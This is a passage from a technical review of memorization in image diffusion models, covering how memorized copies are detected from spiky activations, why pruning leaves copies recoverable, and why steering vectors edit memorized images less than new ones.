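Memorized images may also differ from generalized ones in subject matter. The memorized prompts for Stable Diffusion include groups of podcast covers and phone cases, so a high score could partly reflect the kind of picture rather than memorization. This is less of a concern in the EDM experiment, where the training set contained 50 extra copies of each of the first ten images in every class, so the choice of images to duplicate did not depend on what they looked like. Scoring the same pictures in a second model trained without the duplicates would remove the concern altogether.

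### Detection during sampling

Jing and colleagues measured the same kind of spikiness while EDM was still generating an image. Their sampler lowers the noise level from 80 to 0.002 in 18 steps. At each step, they computed the standard deviation across channels and fed all the values so far into a small recurrent network, which estimated the chance that the finished image would be a copy. They raised an alarm the first time this estimate exceeded a threshold.

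Checking at every step gives 18 chances for a false alarm. To control the overall false alarm rate, they recorded the highest estimate that each generated image that was not a copy received at any step, and set the threshold so that about 5% of these maximums would exceed it. On new images, this method caught 99.6% of copies with a false alarm rate of 5.0%. The average noise level at the decision was 7.68, which falls between steps 7 and 8. Pixel values in this model run from −1 to 1, so noise at that level hides the picture almost completely. A more cautious method, which gave each step an eighteenth of the allowed false alarms, caught 99.4% of copies at an average noise level of 4.90.

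These averages may make a typical alarm look earlier than it is, because the noise level falls steeply at the start. If 3% of alarms came at the first step and the rest at step 8, where the noise level is 5.32, the average noise level would be 7.56. In the one example Jing and colleagues illustrate, the alarm came at step 8. With a single check at a fixed step, detection was moderate at step 8 and nearly complete by step 10.

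Jing and colleagues tested the recurrent network on copies of training images that it had not seen in its own training, so it did not succeed by recognizing particular pictures. But it could use any pattern in the sequence of values, so its accuracy does not show that memorized images are spikier at every noise level. The researchers also excluded the 17,015 intermediate images and tested only this one model.

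### Large activations in ordinary images

Many diffusion transformers have a few extremely large activations whatever image they are processing. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) defines an activation as massive if it is about 100 times the median magnitude in its layer. It reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 had massive activations in a single channel, number 676, at every position in the image. The channel's average value was −44.5 and varied by only 0.5 between positions, while the median magnitude across channels was 0.21. FLUX had two such channels. Stable Diffusion 2.1, a U-Net, had none, so the spikes in version 1.4, also a U-Net, are less likely to come from a channel that is always extremely large.

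These activations are largely unrelated to memorization. In *Massive Activations are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*, Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran Stable Diffusion 3 on 1,000 prompts and found that its largest channel had a value of around 150 for all of them. The value grew as the noise level fell but hardly changed with the text. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that spikiness is a sign of memorization, but a value that is about the same for 1,000 prompts can't be used to distinguish copies from new images.

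A permanent outlier could also hide a spike that does indicate memorization. Suppose a layer has 1,000 channels, all near zero except one at 150. The standard deviation is 4.74. If a memorized image raises another channel to 20, the standard deviation rises to 4.78, an increase of less than 1%. Without the permanent outlier, the same spike would raise the standard deviation from near zero to 0.63. A detector would need to compare each channel with its own usual value or exclude the channels that are always large.

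Zhang and colleagues' detector may avoid the problem in DiT-L/4 because it reads a layer inside a block. Massive activations, which researchers have found in models of several sizes from the same family, occur in the values that one block passes to the next. In the study of visual correspondence, Gan and colleagues found that the normalization inside each block shrinks these outliers considerably. Zhang and colleagues do not report detection results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 or FLUX, where the outliers are well documented.

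Researchers disagree about what the massive channels do. When Gan and colleagues disrupted them in one layer of Stable Diffusion 3, the objects and layout stayed the same but hair, eyes and textures lost detail. The altered image scored higher on an automatic measure of human preference in only 2.8% of comparisons. The team concluded that the channels supply local detail and have little influence on the picture's subject.

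In *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture*, Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) studied five newer models, including FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image, and reached a different conclusion. When they set the largest channels to zero at every layer and step, image quality and the match with the prompt both collapsed. Removing the same number of small channels had little effect. They also generated two images from the same noise with different prompts, and copied the 12 largest channels from the first run into the second within the area of the main subject. The second image moved towards the first prompt while keeping much of its own content.

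The two interventions differ enough that both results could be right. Gan and colleagues changed very few channels in one layer, while Turri and colleagues removed larger sets throughout the network. A channel can also have the same average value for every prompt and still form a different pattern across the image each time. A follow-up, *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), still attributes mainly local detail to the massive channels, but it reports meaningful spatial patterns in them and uses these to improve image matching.

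So a large activation can be part of how a model normally works and can carry information about a new image. In a trained model, only activity that departs from the usual pattern is a sign of memorization.

### Memorization in a few neurons

Hintersdorf and colleagues looked for such departures in individual neurons of Stable Diffusion v1.4's cross-attention value layers, which turn the words of the prompt into the content that image locations draw on. For each memorized prompt, they selected neurons that were far more active than usual, along with the most active neurons in each layer. They switched these off, then switched them back on one at a time to see which had to stay off to prevent the copy.

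The median number of neurons needed was 4 for exact copies and 21 for template copies, and a single neuron was enough for 28 prompts. For exact copies, switching off the selected neurons reduced the median SSCD similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. Even switching off 750 of the selected neurons hardly changed the quality of images from ordinary prompts.

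This supports the idea that memorization involves unusually active units, but Stable Diffusion doesn't match the small network well. In the small network, each stored image has its own unit. In Stable Diffusion, two neurons accounted for 17% of the exact-copy prompts, and one of them was linked to podcast covers in general, so it can't contain the details of each cover.

Hintersdorf and colleagues describe the neurons as a trigger for copying that other parts of the network carry out. They found that value layers in the expanding half of the U-Net barely affected memorization, and that switching off neurons in convolutional layers did not prevent copies. The spikiness detector reads a convolutional block in the expanding half, so the spikes it uses to detect copying are in a different part of the network from the neurons that trigger copying.

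Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located and Deleted*, looked at another part of Stable Diffusion v1.5, the feed-forward layers that follow attention. They scored each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the activation it acts on. For a set of ten memorized prompts, they selected the weights that scored in the top 1% of their row and higher than they did with an empty prompt. The selected weights were similar across ten different sets of prompts, particularly in the early layers and in the expanding half.

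Removing the weights found with one set of memorized prompts, about 1% of the weights in their layers, also reduced copying for other memorized prompts. Chavhan and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on data that repeated 100 images 50 times each. An extraction attack recovered eight of these images before the team removed the selected weights and none afterwards.

The overlap suggests that different memorized images depend on some of the same weights, which again does not fit the idea that each image has its own unit. The overlap may also be partly an artefact of the method, because the comparison was with an empty prompt rather than ordinary prompts, so some of the shared weights may respond to any text.

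### Copies that survive pruning

*Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) found that both methods hide memorized images without removing them. Stable Diffusion receives each prompt as a text embedding, a set of numbers that encodes the words. After pruning, the original prompts rarely produced copies, but other embeddings still did. The table gives the share of memorized images that a model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

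| Model and pruning method | Original prompt | Other embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, neurons chosen by Hintersdorf and colleagues' method | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, weights chosen by Chavhan and colleagues' method | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, neurons chosen by Hintersdorf and colleagues' method | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion v2.0, weights chosen by Chavhan and colleagues' method | 0% | 53% |

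The same test on v1.4 produced no copies of images the model had not memorized, so the embeddings alone do not explain the copies of memorized images.

Kowalczuk and colleagues also compared 100 embeddings that all made the unpruned model generate the same memorized image. They used the same starting noise each time and recorded activations at the first sampling step. In the layers that Hintersdorf and colleagues had searched, the activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different memorized images. In the feed-forward layers, they differed slightly less. The weights selected for pruning also varied with the embedding. With Chavhan and colleagues' method, two selections overlapped by less than 60% in most layers.

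Pruning ten times as many weights with that method removed the copies but badly damaged the model's other images. Fine-tuning the whole network worked better. Afterward, other embeddings could recover only 2% of the memorized images, and image quality did not fall. Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorization is spread through the network.

Their result is strong evidence that the pruned neurons or weights are not the only place where a copy is stored. It is weaker evidence against spikiness, because the two measurements start from opposite ends of sampling. At the first step there is no picture yet, and different embeddings naturally produce different activations. The spikiness detector starts from the finished picture and uses an empty prompt, so if two embeddings lead to the same picture, it receives the same input both times and gives nearly the same score. Many different embeddings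 could therefore lead to one spiky state. Kowalczuk and colleagues suggest something similar when they cite Zhang and colleagues' work to explain why so many embeddings lead to a copy.

### Whether the spike stores the image

A detector can work as long as spikes and copying occur together, even if the spikes don't cause the copying. The connection is closer in the small network, because the one active unit adds the stored image directly to the output, and the network could not produce the copy without it. In Stable Diffusion, many layers follow the one the detector reads, and skip connections carry information around it. A spike there could mean that the network has recognized a familiar picture whose details are stored in weights elsewhere.

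Intervening on the spiking channels would help separate these possibilities. If the channels are necessary for the copy, silencing them during sampling should prevent it, regardless of which embedding is used. The same change would also have to leave ordinary images intact, because silencing massive channels damages any picture, and that damage alone would lower its similarity to a training image. Hintersdorf and colleagues included a control of this kind for their neurons, but silencing those neurons did not prevent copying with other embeddings.

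Even a successful result would show only that the channels are necessary. One could test whether they carry the picture by copying their activity into a run with different noise and an unrelated prompt, much as Turri and colleagues did with massive channels, and checking whether the memorized image appears. Zhang and colleagues' detection experiments measured the channels without changing them, so they show that spikes predict memorization in these three models, but not whether the spikes store or produce the copy.

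## The experiment: steering memorized and generalized images

Zhang and colleagues also added style vectors to activations inside Stable Diffusion and compared how memorized and generalized images responded. They report a contrast between the two groups but support it only with example pictures, so its size and frequency remain unknown.

### Set-up in Stable Diffusion v1.4

For each style, Zhang and colleagues generated 100 images and recorded their activations at step 10 of the model's 1,000 noise steps, where a picture is almost free of noise. They took the activations from the conditional pass, which used a prompt for the style, and averaged them into one number per channel. In the coarsest layers they steered, which have 1,280 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, each number is an average of 6,400 values.

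The steered layers are all in the first two blocks of the half of the U-Net that expands the image. One of them contains the point the spikiness detector reads. Zhang and colleagues list five layers in one place and mention six in another. The two blocks contain six layers of this kind, so the list probably omits one.

They then used 40 steps and a guidance scale of 3.5 to generate the images to be edited, adding the vectors to the conditional pass during the last 20 steps. They repeated this at several strengths. If the steps are evenly spaced, steering starts at a noise level of about 1.6, while the vectors come from a noise level of about 0.1, so the vectors may fit the first steered steps poorly. They made the vectors in the same way for both groups of images, so this mismatch does not obviously explain any difference in how the groups respond.

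### What the pictures showed

Zhang and colleagues describe the edits of generalized images as smooth and monotonic, meaning that each increase in strength adds more of the style. They call the response of memorized images "brittle, threshold-like", but they also write that these images show "minimal editing effects". On their project page, they go further and say that steering does not work on memorized images. The threshold description conflicts with the other two, because an image that jumps to a new style at some strength has changed a great deal.

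The examples aren't enough to tell which description is right. Zhang and colleagues report no steerability score and no count of how many images responded in each way. They say they use steering to study how representations relate to generation, not to compete with existing editing methods, so they have a good reason to skip a comparison with other editors. But the comparison between memorized and generalized images still needs numbers. Butt and colleagues found that ordinary images can also jump when steered along a fixed direction, so a few examples don't show that jumps are more common among memorized images.

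Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment using a single layer both to compute the vector and to apply it. The pictures closely matched the earlier ones, and the contrast between the two groups remained, so the contrast is unlikely to come from an interaction between several edits in a row. The layer they chose is in the block after the one the spikiness detector uses, and they do not report how spiky that layer's activations are.

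They also tried steering Stable Diffusion 3.5 to make pictures darker or redder. They averaged 200 reference images for each edit, steered at four blocks and raised the guidance scale to 4.5. They describe this model's representation space as "more elusive" and suspect the cause is its adaptive normalization, which rescales and shifts each channel according to the prompt and the noise level.

They steered this model only during "steps 35–30" of 40. This probably means a short stretch near the beginning, since their sampling equation counts down to zero. In v1.4, they steered the whole second half.

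The Stable Diffusion 3.5 trial suggests that averaged vectors can change brightness and colour in a newer model. It provides no evidence that memorized images resist steering in that model, because Zhang and colleagues do not say that any of the images in the trial were memorized.

### Three kinds of resistance

An image can resist steering in three ways. It can change little at any strength, stay the same up to a certain strength and then change all at once, or change only when the strength is high enough to damage the picture. In the second case, steering can still make a large edit, but it can't control the stages in between. In the third, no strength produces a useful edit.

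An experiment can easily mistake one kind for another. Suppose an image's attribute score, such as how much it looks like a watercolour, follows

score = ½ (1 + tanh(k(a − m))),

where a is the steering strength, m is the strength that produces half the full effect, and k sets how sharply the score rises around m. With k = 1, an image with m = 2 scores 0.98 at a strength of 4, and an image with m = 6 scores 0.02. If the experiment stopped there, the second image would seem impossible to steer. At a strength of 8, both score at least 0.98.

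The spacing of the strengths matters too. With m = 3, a curve with k = 1 rises from 10% to 90% of the full effect between strengths of 1.9 and 4.1. With k = 10, it does so between 2.9 and 3.1. Testing only strengths of 1 and 5 would show a jump from almost nothing to almost the full effect in both cases.

Some threshold is normal in steering. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a tanh-shaped curve from a simplified language model, and its predictions held in real ones more often than not. If images behave similarly, the question is whether memorized images have narrower transitions than generalized ones or only need higher strengths.

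### A measurable definition

To measure steerability, a researcher could generate many memorized and generalized images, each from several seeds, and regenerate each one from the same noise at closely spaced steering strengths. At each strength, the researcher would record an attribute score, the SSCD similarity to the training image, and image quality. An image is steerable to the extent that its attribute score rises in small steps before its quality falls.

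Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) used much of this procedure in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, on three non-diffusion models that produce images piece by piece. For each of eight concepts, such as age and colour, they steered images from 20 neutral prompts. An AI judge saw each steered image next to its unsteered version, in random order, and picked the one that showed more of the concept. The researchers plotted the share of correct picks against steering strength and took the area under the curve, scaled from 0 to 1. Vectors computed from images and applied to the middle layers scored 0.83 in one model and 0.44 and 0.43 in the others. The researchers scored quality separately and raised the strength until the images broke down, so they did not miss responses that appeared only at high strength.

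Zeng and colleagues' method would need two changes to compare memorized and generalized images. The judge's choice counts a barely visible change as a full success, so a graded score would better distinguish gradual changes from jumps. They also chose a different range of strengths for each model and setting, but this comparison would need the same range for both groups. If each group's range ended at its own breaking point, a memorized image that needed four times the strength could look as responsive as a generalized one.

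Research on language models often uses a slope instead. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) defines steerability as the slope of the best-fit line through the average scores at different strengths. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses the same slope and also counts the examples that move in the wrong direction. That count would be useful for memorized images, because an average near zero could come from images that barely move or from images that move in opposite directions.

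Neither a slope nor an area identifies a jump, as three invented images show:

| Response | Attribute scores at strengths 0 to 4 | Slope | Area | Largest single rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Jump | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Little change | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The image that jumps is the most steerable of the three when steerability is measured by slope. Researchers can detect the jump by calculating the largest rise between neighbouring strengths for each image before averaging.

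Comparing the two groups at a single strength would also be misleading. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered language models in ordinary chat and as agents with tools. In one model, the effect in the agent setting was 10 times the effect in chat at a low strength, but 0.84 times at a high one. The effect levelled off at nearly the same size in both settings, but it reached half its maximum at a strength of 20.6 in the agent setting and 33.0 in chat. If memorized images differ from generalized ones in the same way, Zhang and colleagues' vectors would work on memorized images at higher strengths.

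Pinto also shows why the analysis should exclude strengths at which the output has broken down. In another model, the response in the agent setting rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, where the text was incoherent. A curve fitted to all the points put the agent setting's midpoint 20.4 units above chat's, although the observed scores crossed the halfway level 3.6 units earlier.

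SSCD measures copying, while the attribute score measures whether steering produced the intended style. A memorized photograph that steering has turned into a watercolour could still score as a copy, so high scores on both would mean that the edit worked and the copied composition survived. If SSCD falls while the attribute score stays low, steering has disrupted the copy without producing the style. *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) warns that SSCD can miss fine differences in layout or style because it reduces each image to one list of numbers.

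A generalized image has no training image to compare with, so the fairest measure for both groups is each image's similarity to its own unsteered version. For the memorized group, SSCD similarity to the training image is an additional measure. *SolidMark* (2025) recommends counting copies at several similarity thresholds, since the result can depend on the threshold chosen.

*Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) shows that an experiment of this size is practical. It tests 500 memorized prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.4, with 2,000 images for each method, and plots average SSCD similarity to the training images against image quality and the match with the prompt. Its own steering method, designed to prevent copying, changed images from memorized prompts more than images from ordinary ones. Memorized images therefore respond to some interventions during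 sampling, although this method adjusts the sampling path instead of adding a style vector.

Exact copies and template copies should be plotted as separate curves. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports the two groups separately in tests of methods that reduce copying, with four images per prompt and confidence intervals. Random vectors of the same length would be a useful control. If they changed generalized images as much as the style vector did, the contrast with memorized images would reflect sensitivity to any disturbance and would be little evidence about style.

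### Edits to images at different stages of memorization

Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026), in *From Gist to Verbatim*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They made a model memorize one image at a time and tested at successive stages whether an edit to that image survived. They edited the image given to the model rather than adding anything to its activations.

They left the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 unchanged and added eight trainable vectors, 8,192 numbers in all, which enter the network through cross-attention alongside an empty prompt. They trained these vectors, which they call a memory, on a single target image with the usual denoising objective. After about 100 steps, the memory made the model generate the same sort of subject in varied poses and surroundings. By about 2,500 steps, it typically made the model generate the target itself from any starting noise.

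For the editing test, Saglietti and colleagues used ten faces that the model had generated. A separate editing model made two altered versions of each, changing the pose, expression, accessory or background. The researchers added noise to each altered picture, up to step 800 of 1,000, then used Stable Diffusion, with the memory attached, to denoise it. At that step the noise level is about 5, so little of the picture remains visible. They generated two outputs per altered picture, or 40 for each stage of training. They then used the image-recognition network DINOv2 to measure how far each output was from the altered picture and from the original.

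A lightly trained memory preserved the edits. After 50 steps, the average distance to the altered picture was 0.31, compared with 0.40 when the model had no memory to use. After 5,000 steps, that distance had risen to 0.46, and the distance to the original had fallen to 0.18, from 0.63 before training. The share of outputs that reverted to the original rose from 3% before training to 80% after 800 steps and 93% (37 of 40) after 5,000. The other three outputs were blurred or resembled neither picture.

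Two controls support the view that the memory caused the reversion. Without a memory, the outputs stayed at a distance of 0.66 from the original, so the model did not return to it unaided. When Saglietti and colleagues put the original through the same process with a fully trained memory, the output was only 0.06 away from it, so noising and denoising alone did not spoil the picture. Sharpness also rose during training, which is evidence against a general breakdown.

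The result changes when less noise hides the edit. With noise added only up to step 400, the distance to the altered picture rose from 0.08 before training to 0.51 after 5,000 training steps. The distance to the original fell from 0.42 to 0.34 over the first 800 training steps, then rose to 0.51. By the end of training, the pictures on average resembled neither the edit nor the original. Saglietti and colleagues classify an output more than 0.5 away from both pictures as a failure. Their conclusion that the original replaces the edits without damage holds for the stronger noise but not for this milder setting, which is also closer to Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where steering starts at about step 500.

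Because the same faces appear at every stage of memorization, differences in subject matter can't explain the change, as they could if the experiment compared two sets of prompts. But Saglietti and colleagues did not vary the size of the edit, so the experiment does not show whether a memorized image would change gradually or abruptly as the edit became stronger.

The memory's vectors also grew during training, from an average length of 0.32 to between 29 and 38 over 5,000 steps, so a fully trained memory might override edits partly because its longer vectors have more influence. In a test on one image, halving the length of a fully trained memory's vectors restored much of the variety in the outputs. Lengthening a lightly trained memory's vectors to match those of a fully trained one did not make it reproduce the target, so length alone does not create a copy. Saglietti and colleagues did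 not repeat the editing test with these rescaled memories.

Recognition also declined with more training. The researchers trained a memory for each of 30 people, then tested which memory most helped the model denoise a new picture of one of them. The right person's memory helped most for 77% of the pictures after 25 training steps and for 12% after 5,000. By then, one person's memory helped most for 199 of the 300 pictures. This fits the loss of editability, since a new picture of a person is much like an edit of the stored one.

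Stable Diffusion v1.4 stores memorized training images in its weights, whereas these memories are a separate input. Saglietti and colleagues partly addressed this difference by making a small change to the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 so that it memorized one image, leaving the layers that read the prompt unchanged. During training, the model again produced varied, related pictures before it produced the copy. The team did not test whether edits survived in that version.

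## From spiky representation to resistance: the argument tested

On their project page, Zhang and colleagues describe a memorized image's code as the "retrieval of a specific training example" through one strongly active neuron. They do not spell out how this spike would make the image resist steering. The argument needs three premises, some better supported than others.

| Premise | In the small network | In trained models |
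|---|---|---|
| A memorized image has a spiky code | Proved for one of several equally good solutions, and observed after training | Observed in three models |
| Near that code, the denoiser returns one stored image | Follows from the weights | Observed in two models, without published counts |
| An added vector therefore does little until it outweighs the spike | False for a single denoising step | Assumed |

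### One step moves both kinds of image equally

The small network decodes its code h by multiplying it by a matrix, W₂. Adding a steering vector v at strength a gives

W₂(h + a v) = W₂h + a W₂v.

The second term does not contain h. Let u = W₂v, the picture that the steering vector decodes to. If u brightens a pixel by 0.1, steering at strength 1 brightens it by 0.1 whether h has a single value of 5 or 25 values of 1. Because v is the average code of images in the target style, u is roughly the average of those images after denoising. The decoder adds up the contributions of the units, so a spike in h can't block u.

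Adding the vector before the ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, would create a threshold. Units that belong to other clusters have negative inputs, so a weak vector would leave them off. But the same is true for generalized images. In Zhang and colleagues' proof, the bound on how far those inputs lie below zero depends mainly on the lengths of the cluster means and the angles between them. It does not depend on how many units the image's own cluster uses.

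### How an edit survives the remaining steps

Sampling runs the denoiser dozens of times, and each run receives an image that already contains the edit, so later runs might remove it. The following calculation combines the network from Zhang and colleagues with the ordinary sampling rule, and is not in their paper.

Let s = −ln σ, so that s rises by 0.69 whenever the noise level halves. In very small steps, the rule that moves the noisy image y towards the denoiser's estimate becomes

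dy/ds = D(y) − y.

Steering adds a u to the estimate. Let d be the difference between the steered and unsteered noisy images at the same noise level. While d is small, the denoiser's response to it is J d, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that says how a small change in the input changes the output. Along a direction that the Jacobian multiplies by k,

dd/ds = −(1 − k)d + a u.

The number k is the share of an existing edit that the denoiser passes on. If k is constant, the edit after s has risen by S is

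d = a u (1 − e^(−(1 − k)S)) / (1 − k),

or a u S when k is exactly 1.

Suppose steering runs from a noise level of 1 down to 0.02, so that S = ln 50 = 3.91. The final edit is 0.98 a u with k = 0 and 3.91 a u with k = 1. The edit levels off when k = 0 because each run of the denoiser discards the edit it receives and supplies only a new push of a u. If the noise level halves at each step, the edit over the first three steps grows to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875 times a u with k = 0, and to 0.5, 1 and 1.5 times a u with k = 1.

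In the small network, a memorized image activates one unit. The Jacobian then preserves almost all of a change along the stored image's direction and removes any change perpendicular to it. A style change therefore has k = 0, except for any part that only strengthens or weakens the stored image. For a generalized image, k = V/(V + σ²) along each direction that its block represents, where V is the cluster's variance in that direction. This k rises as the noise falls.

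| Direction of the edit | Final edit, in multiples of a u |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular to a stored image (k = 0) | 0.98 |
| Within a generalized cluster, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.26 |
| Within a generalized cluster, standard deviation 1 | 3.72 |
| Idealized generalized image (k = 1) | 3.91 |

The memorized image changes as little as a quarter as much as a non-memorized one, which fits the description of "minimal editing effects". But the change is still proportional to the steering strength, so steering up to four times as strongly would make up the difference.

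The calculation also weakens the link between spikiness and resistance. Splitting a stored image across 25 weaker units gives it a balanced code without changing the network's output for any input. The Jacobian is therefore unchanged, and the image resists steering just as much. The resistance arises because the denoiser's output does not respond to changes in its input. The spiky code only accompanies this in the solution that training found.

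Generalized images can resist steering for the same reason. If the target style belongs to a different cluster from the source image, the units that represent it are off, and k is near 0 for most of the edit. Steering is smooth in this network only if the style already varies among images in the source image's cluster.

### How a threshold can appear

A large edit can switch on another block of units, which changes k. Suppose the stored image has length 5 and the target picture has one unit of its own. That unit's pattern has length 1 and a cosine of −0.2 with the stored image, so the unit's input starts at 5 × (−0.2) = −1 and the unit is off. Once the edit exceeds about 1, the unit switches on and starts passing the edit on to later steps.

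The table shows this process as the noise level falls from 1 to 0.02. Its values are calculated without the random noise, assuming that each active unit fully reproduces its own direction.

| Size of the push a u | Amount of target picture at the end | Amount of stored picture left | Edit from the same push with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
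| 3 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 11.7 |

Doubling the push from 1 to 2 makes the edit more than four times as large. The edit's growth rate changes at the threshold, but the response is continuous, so finely spaced strengths would produce the intermediate stages. Someone who tried only pushes of 1 and 3 would miss these stages and see one picture replace another.

A real jump requires a k above 1, so that the denoiser amplifies small differences. This happens in the ideal denoiser for two training points, −1 and +1. Halfway between them, its Jacobian is 1/σ², which is 4 at a noise level of 0.5. If a sample starts at +1 with a noise level of 1 and is steered towards −1 over the same range as before, a constant push of 0.9 gives a final value of about 0.1, while a push of 1.1 gives about −1.9. Only a narrow range of strengths gives a final value between these.

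Two plausible new pictures could compete in the same way as two stored images. The denoiser's k may then also be above 1, which could explain some of the jumps that Butt and colleagues saw in ordinary images.

### Jacobians in trained models

Zhang and colleagues examined the Jacobians of Stable Diffusion v1.4, EDM and their own small network using singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into directions and the factor by which it scales each one. They found that the Jacobian near a memorized image was "extremely low-rank", with the copied image as its dominant direction, while the Jacobian near a generalized image reflected the wider structure of the data.

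The calculation requires that pattern, since a low-rank Jacobian has a k near 0 in most directions. But they present the decompositions as plots and do not count the directions the Jacobian keeps or say how many images they examined. They also do not report how the Jacobian acts on the change their steering vector produces, which matters because even a low-rank Jacobian passes on a change that lies along one of the directions it keeps.

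Mahajan, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *JaRS*, measured the response to one specific edit. To locate copied regions within an image, they computed full Jacobians of Stable Diffusion v1.4, whose compressed images consist of 16,384 numbers in four channels. Each row of the Jacobian describes how one output number responds to changes in the input. Adding up the row's entries for that number's own channel gives its response when the whole channel shifts by the same small amount. The sum is 1 if the denoiser passes the shift on in full and 0 if the shift has no effect. The row sum is therefore a measured k for a uniform shift, which mostly changes brightness or colour.

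The measurements come from 37 images at step 15 of 50. The last column of the table gives the result of the formula above for the median measurements, again for noise levels from 1 to 0.02.

| Where | Median row sum | Final edit if k stayed constant, in multiples of a u |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| Template copies, outside the copied region | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| Template copies, inside the copied region | 0.41 | 1.5 |
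| Copies of the prompt's own training image | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Copies of another training image | 0.58 | 1.9 |

On these figures, the same push would change an ordinary image about 1.7 times as much as a full copy, much less than the fourfold difference in the ideal case. The gap was wider in a diffusion transformer that Mahajan and colleagues trained on 70,000 faces, 20 of which they duplicated 100 times each. The median row sum was 0.97 for new faces and 0.45 for near-copies of the duplicated ones, so the same push would change a new face 2.3 times as much as a near-copy. This model takes no prompt, so text cannot account for the difference.

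The gap is probably smaller than these constant values suggest, because k rises during sampling. Step 15 corresponds to a noise level of about 3, and the steering by Zhang and colleagues starts later, at about 1.6. Mahajan and colleagues also tracked the least responsive parts of each image, using the location at the 10th percentile of response. At step 40, their scores imply an average row sum there of 0.73 for template copies and 0.90 for ordinary images. By the last step, it was at least 0.97 in every category.

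The value of k would stay at 0 to the end only if the model stored an image exactly. A trained model stores it with some blur, so once the noise is smaller than the blur, the denoiser starts to preserve small changes. The case with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the earlier table describes such a blurred copy equally well, and its final edit of 2.26 a u is more than half of the ideal maximum.

Guidance could widen the gap again. Mahajan and colleagues measured only the conditional pass, while the sampler also uses the unconditional one. At a guidance scale of 3.5, the combined k is 3.5 times the conditional k minus 2.5 times the unconditional k. Suppose a memorized image has a k of 0.54 in the conditional pass but an ordinary 0.88 in the unconditional pass. The combined k is then −0.31, so the sampler works against the edit. The final edit would be 0.76 a u, compared with 3.1 a u for an ordinary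 image. We don't know whether the unconditional pass behaves this way, so this is only a possible cause of stronger resistance.

A uniform shift also only approximates a style such as watercolour. *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) measured the curvature of the log-probability, which is how sharply an image becomes less probable as it changes. For an ideal denoiser, k = 1 − σ²c, where c is the curvature in the direction of the edit. In Stable Diffusion with a randomly chosen prompt, the curvature was nearly equal in all directions at high noise and varied much more between directions at low noise.

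Part of that increase comes from scale. At a noise level of 3, k falls from 1 to 0 as curvature rises from 0 to 0.11, while at a noise level of 0.1, curvature must rise to 100 for k to fall as far. Still, the result gives reason to expect k to differ between edits late in sampling, when the steering takes place. Near an exact copy, by contrast, *Spectral Signatures* predicts nearly equal curvature in all directions, so k would be near 0 for both style and brightness.

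Template copies allow a test of the explanation within a single image. If the row sums at step 15 predict how much steering changes a region, the same vector should change the free region about twice as much as the copied one. This comparison would keep the prompt, starting noise and steering vector the same. It would still need to control for content, because Mahajan and colleagues also found low row sums in plain studio backgrounds of ordinary images. Zhang and colleagues show whole images and do not compare regions.

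### Normalization beside a spike

The decoder in a trained model is not linear, so a spike could weaken a steering vector within a single step. Normalization layers could cause this, for example, because they rescale activations to a standard size. If a spike makes the activation larger, the layer also shrinks whatever steering has added to it.

Suppose an activation has 1,000 channels with values of 1 or −1, which gives it a length of 31.6. Changing one channel to 100 creates a spike and raises the length to 104.9. If we add a steering vector of length 10, perpendicular to the activation, and the layer scales the result to length 1, the vector's part of the result has length 0.30 without the spike and 0.09 with it. Restoring that length to 0.30 with the spike present takes a vector about 3.3 times as long. The third premise, that the vector has to outweigh the spike, holds in this case.

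Little evidence supports this mechanism. Zhang and colleagues mention normalization only as a difficulty with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and don't use it to explain the contrast in version 1.4.

The mechanism also depends on the activation's length, so a balanced activation of length 104.9 would shrink the vector just as much as a concentrated one of the same length. In the small network, memorized and generalized images of the same size have codes of about the same length, so adding a normalization layer would affect both alike. The detection results show that memorized images have more concentrated activations in trained models, but Zhang and colleagues do not report whether those activations are longer at the layers they steer.

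The type of normalization matters too. The U-Net in Stable Diffusion v1.4 divides its channels into 32 groups and rescales each group separately, using the standard deviation over all the group's channels and positions. In a group of 80 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, with 5,120 values and a standard deviation of 1, a single value of 100 raises the standard deviation to 1.7. The steering vector then keeps 58% of its effect in that group and all of it in the other 31. A narrow spike would therefore weaken steering only slightly, while a channel that is large across the whole image, or spikes in many groups, could weaken it much more.

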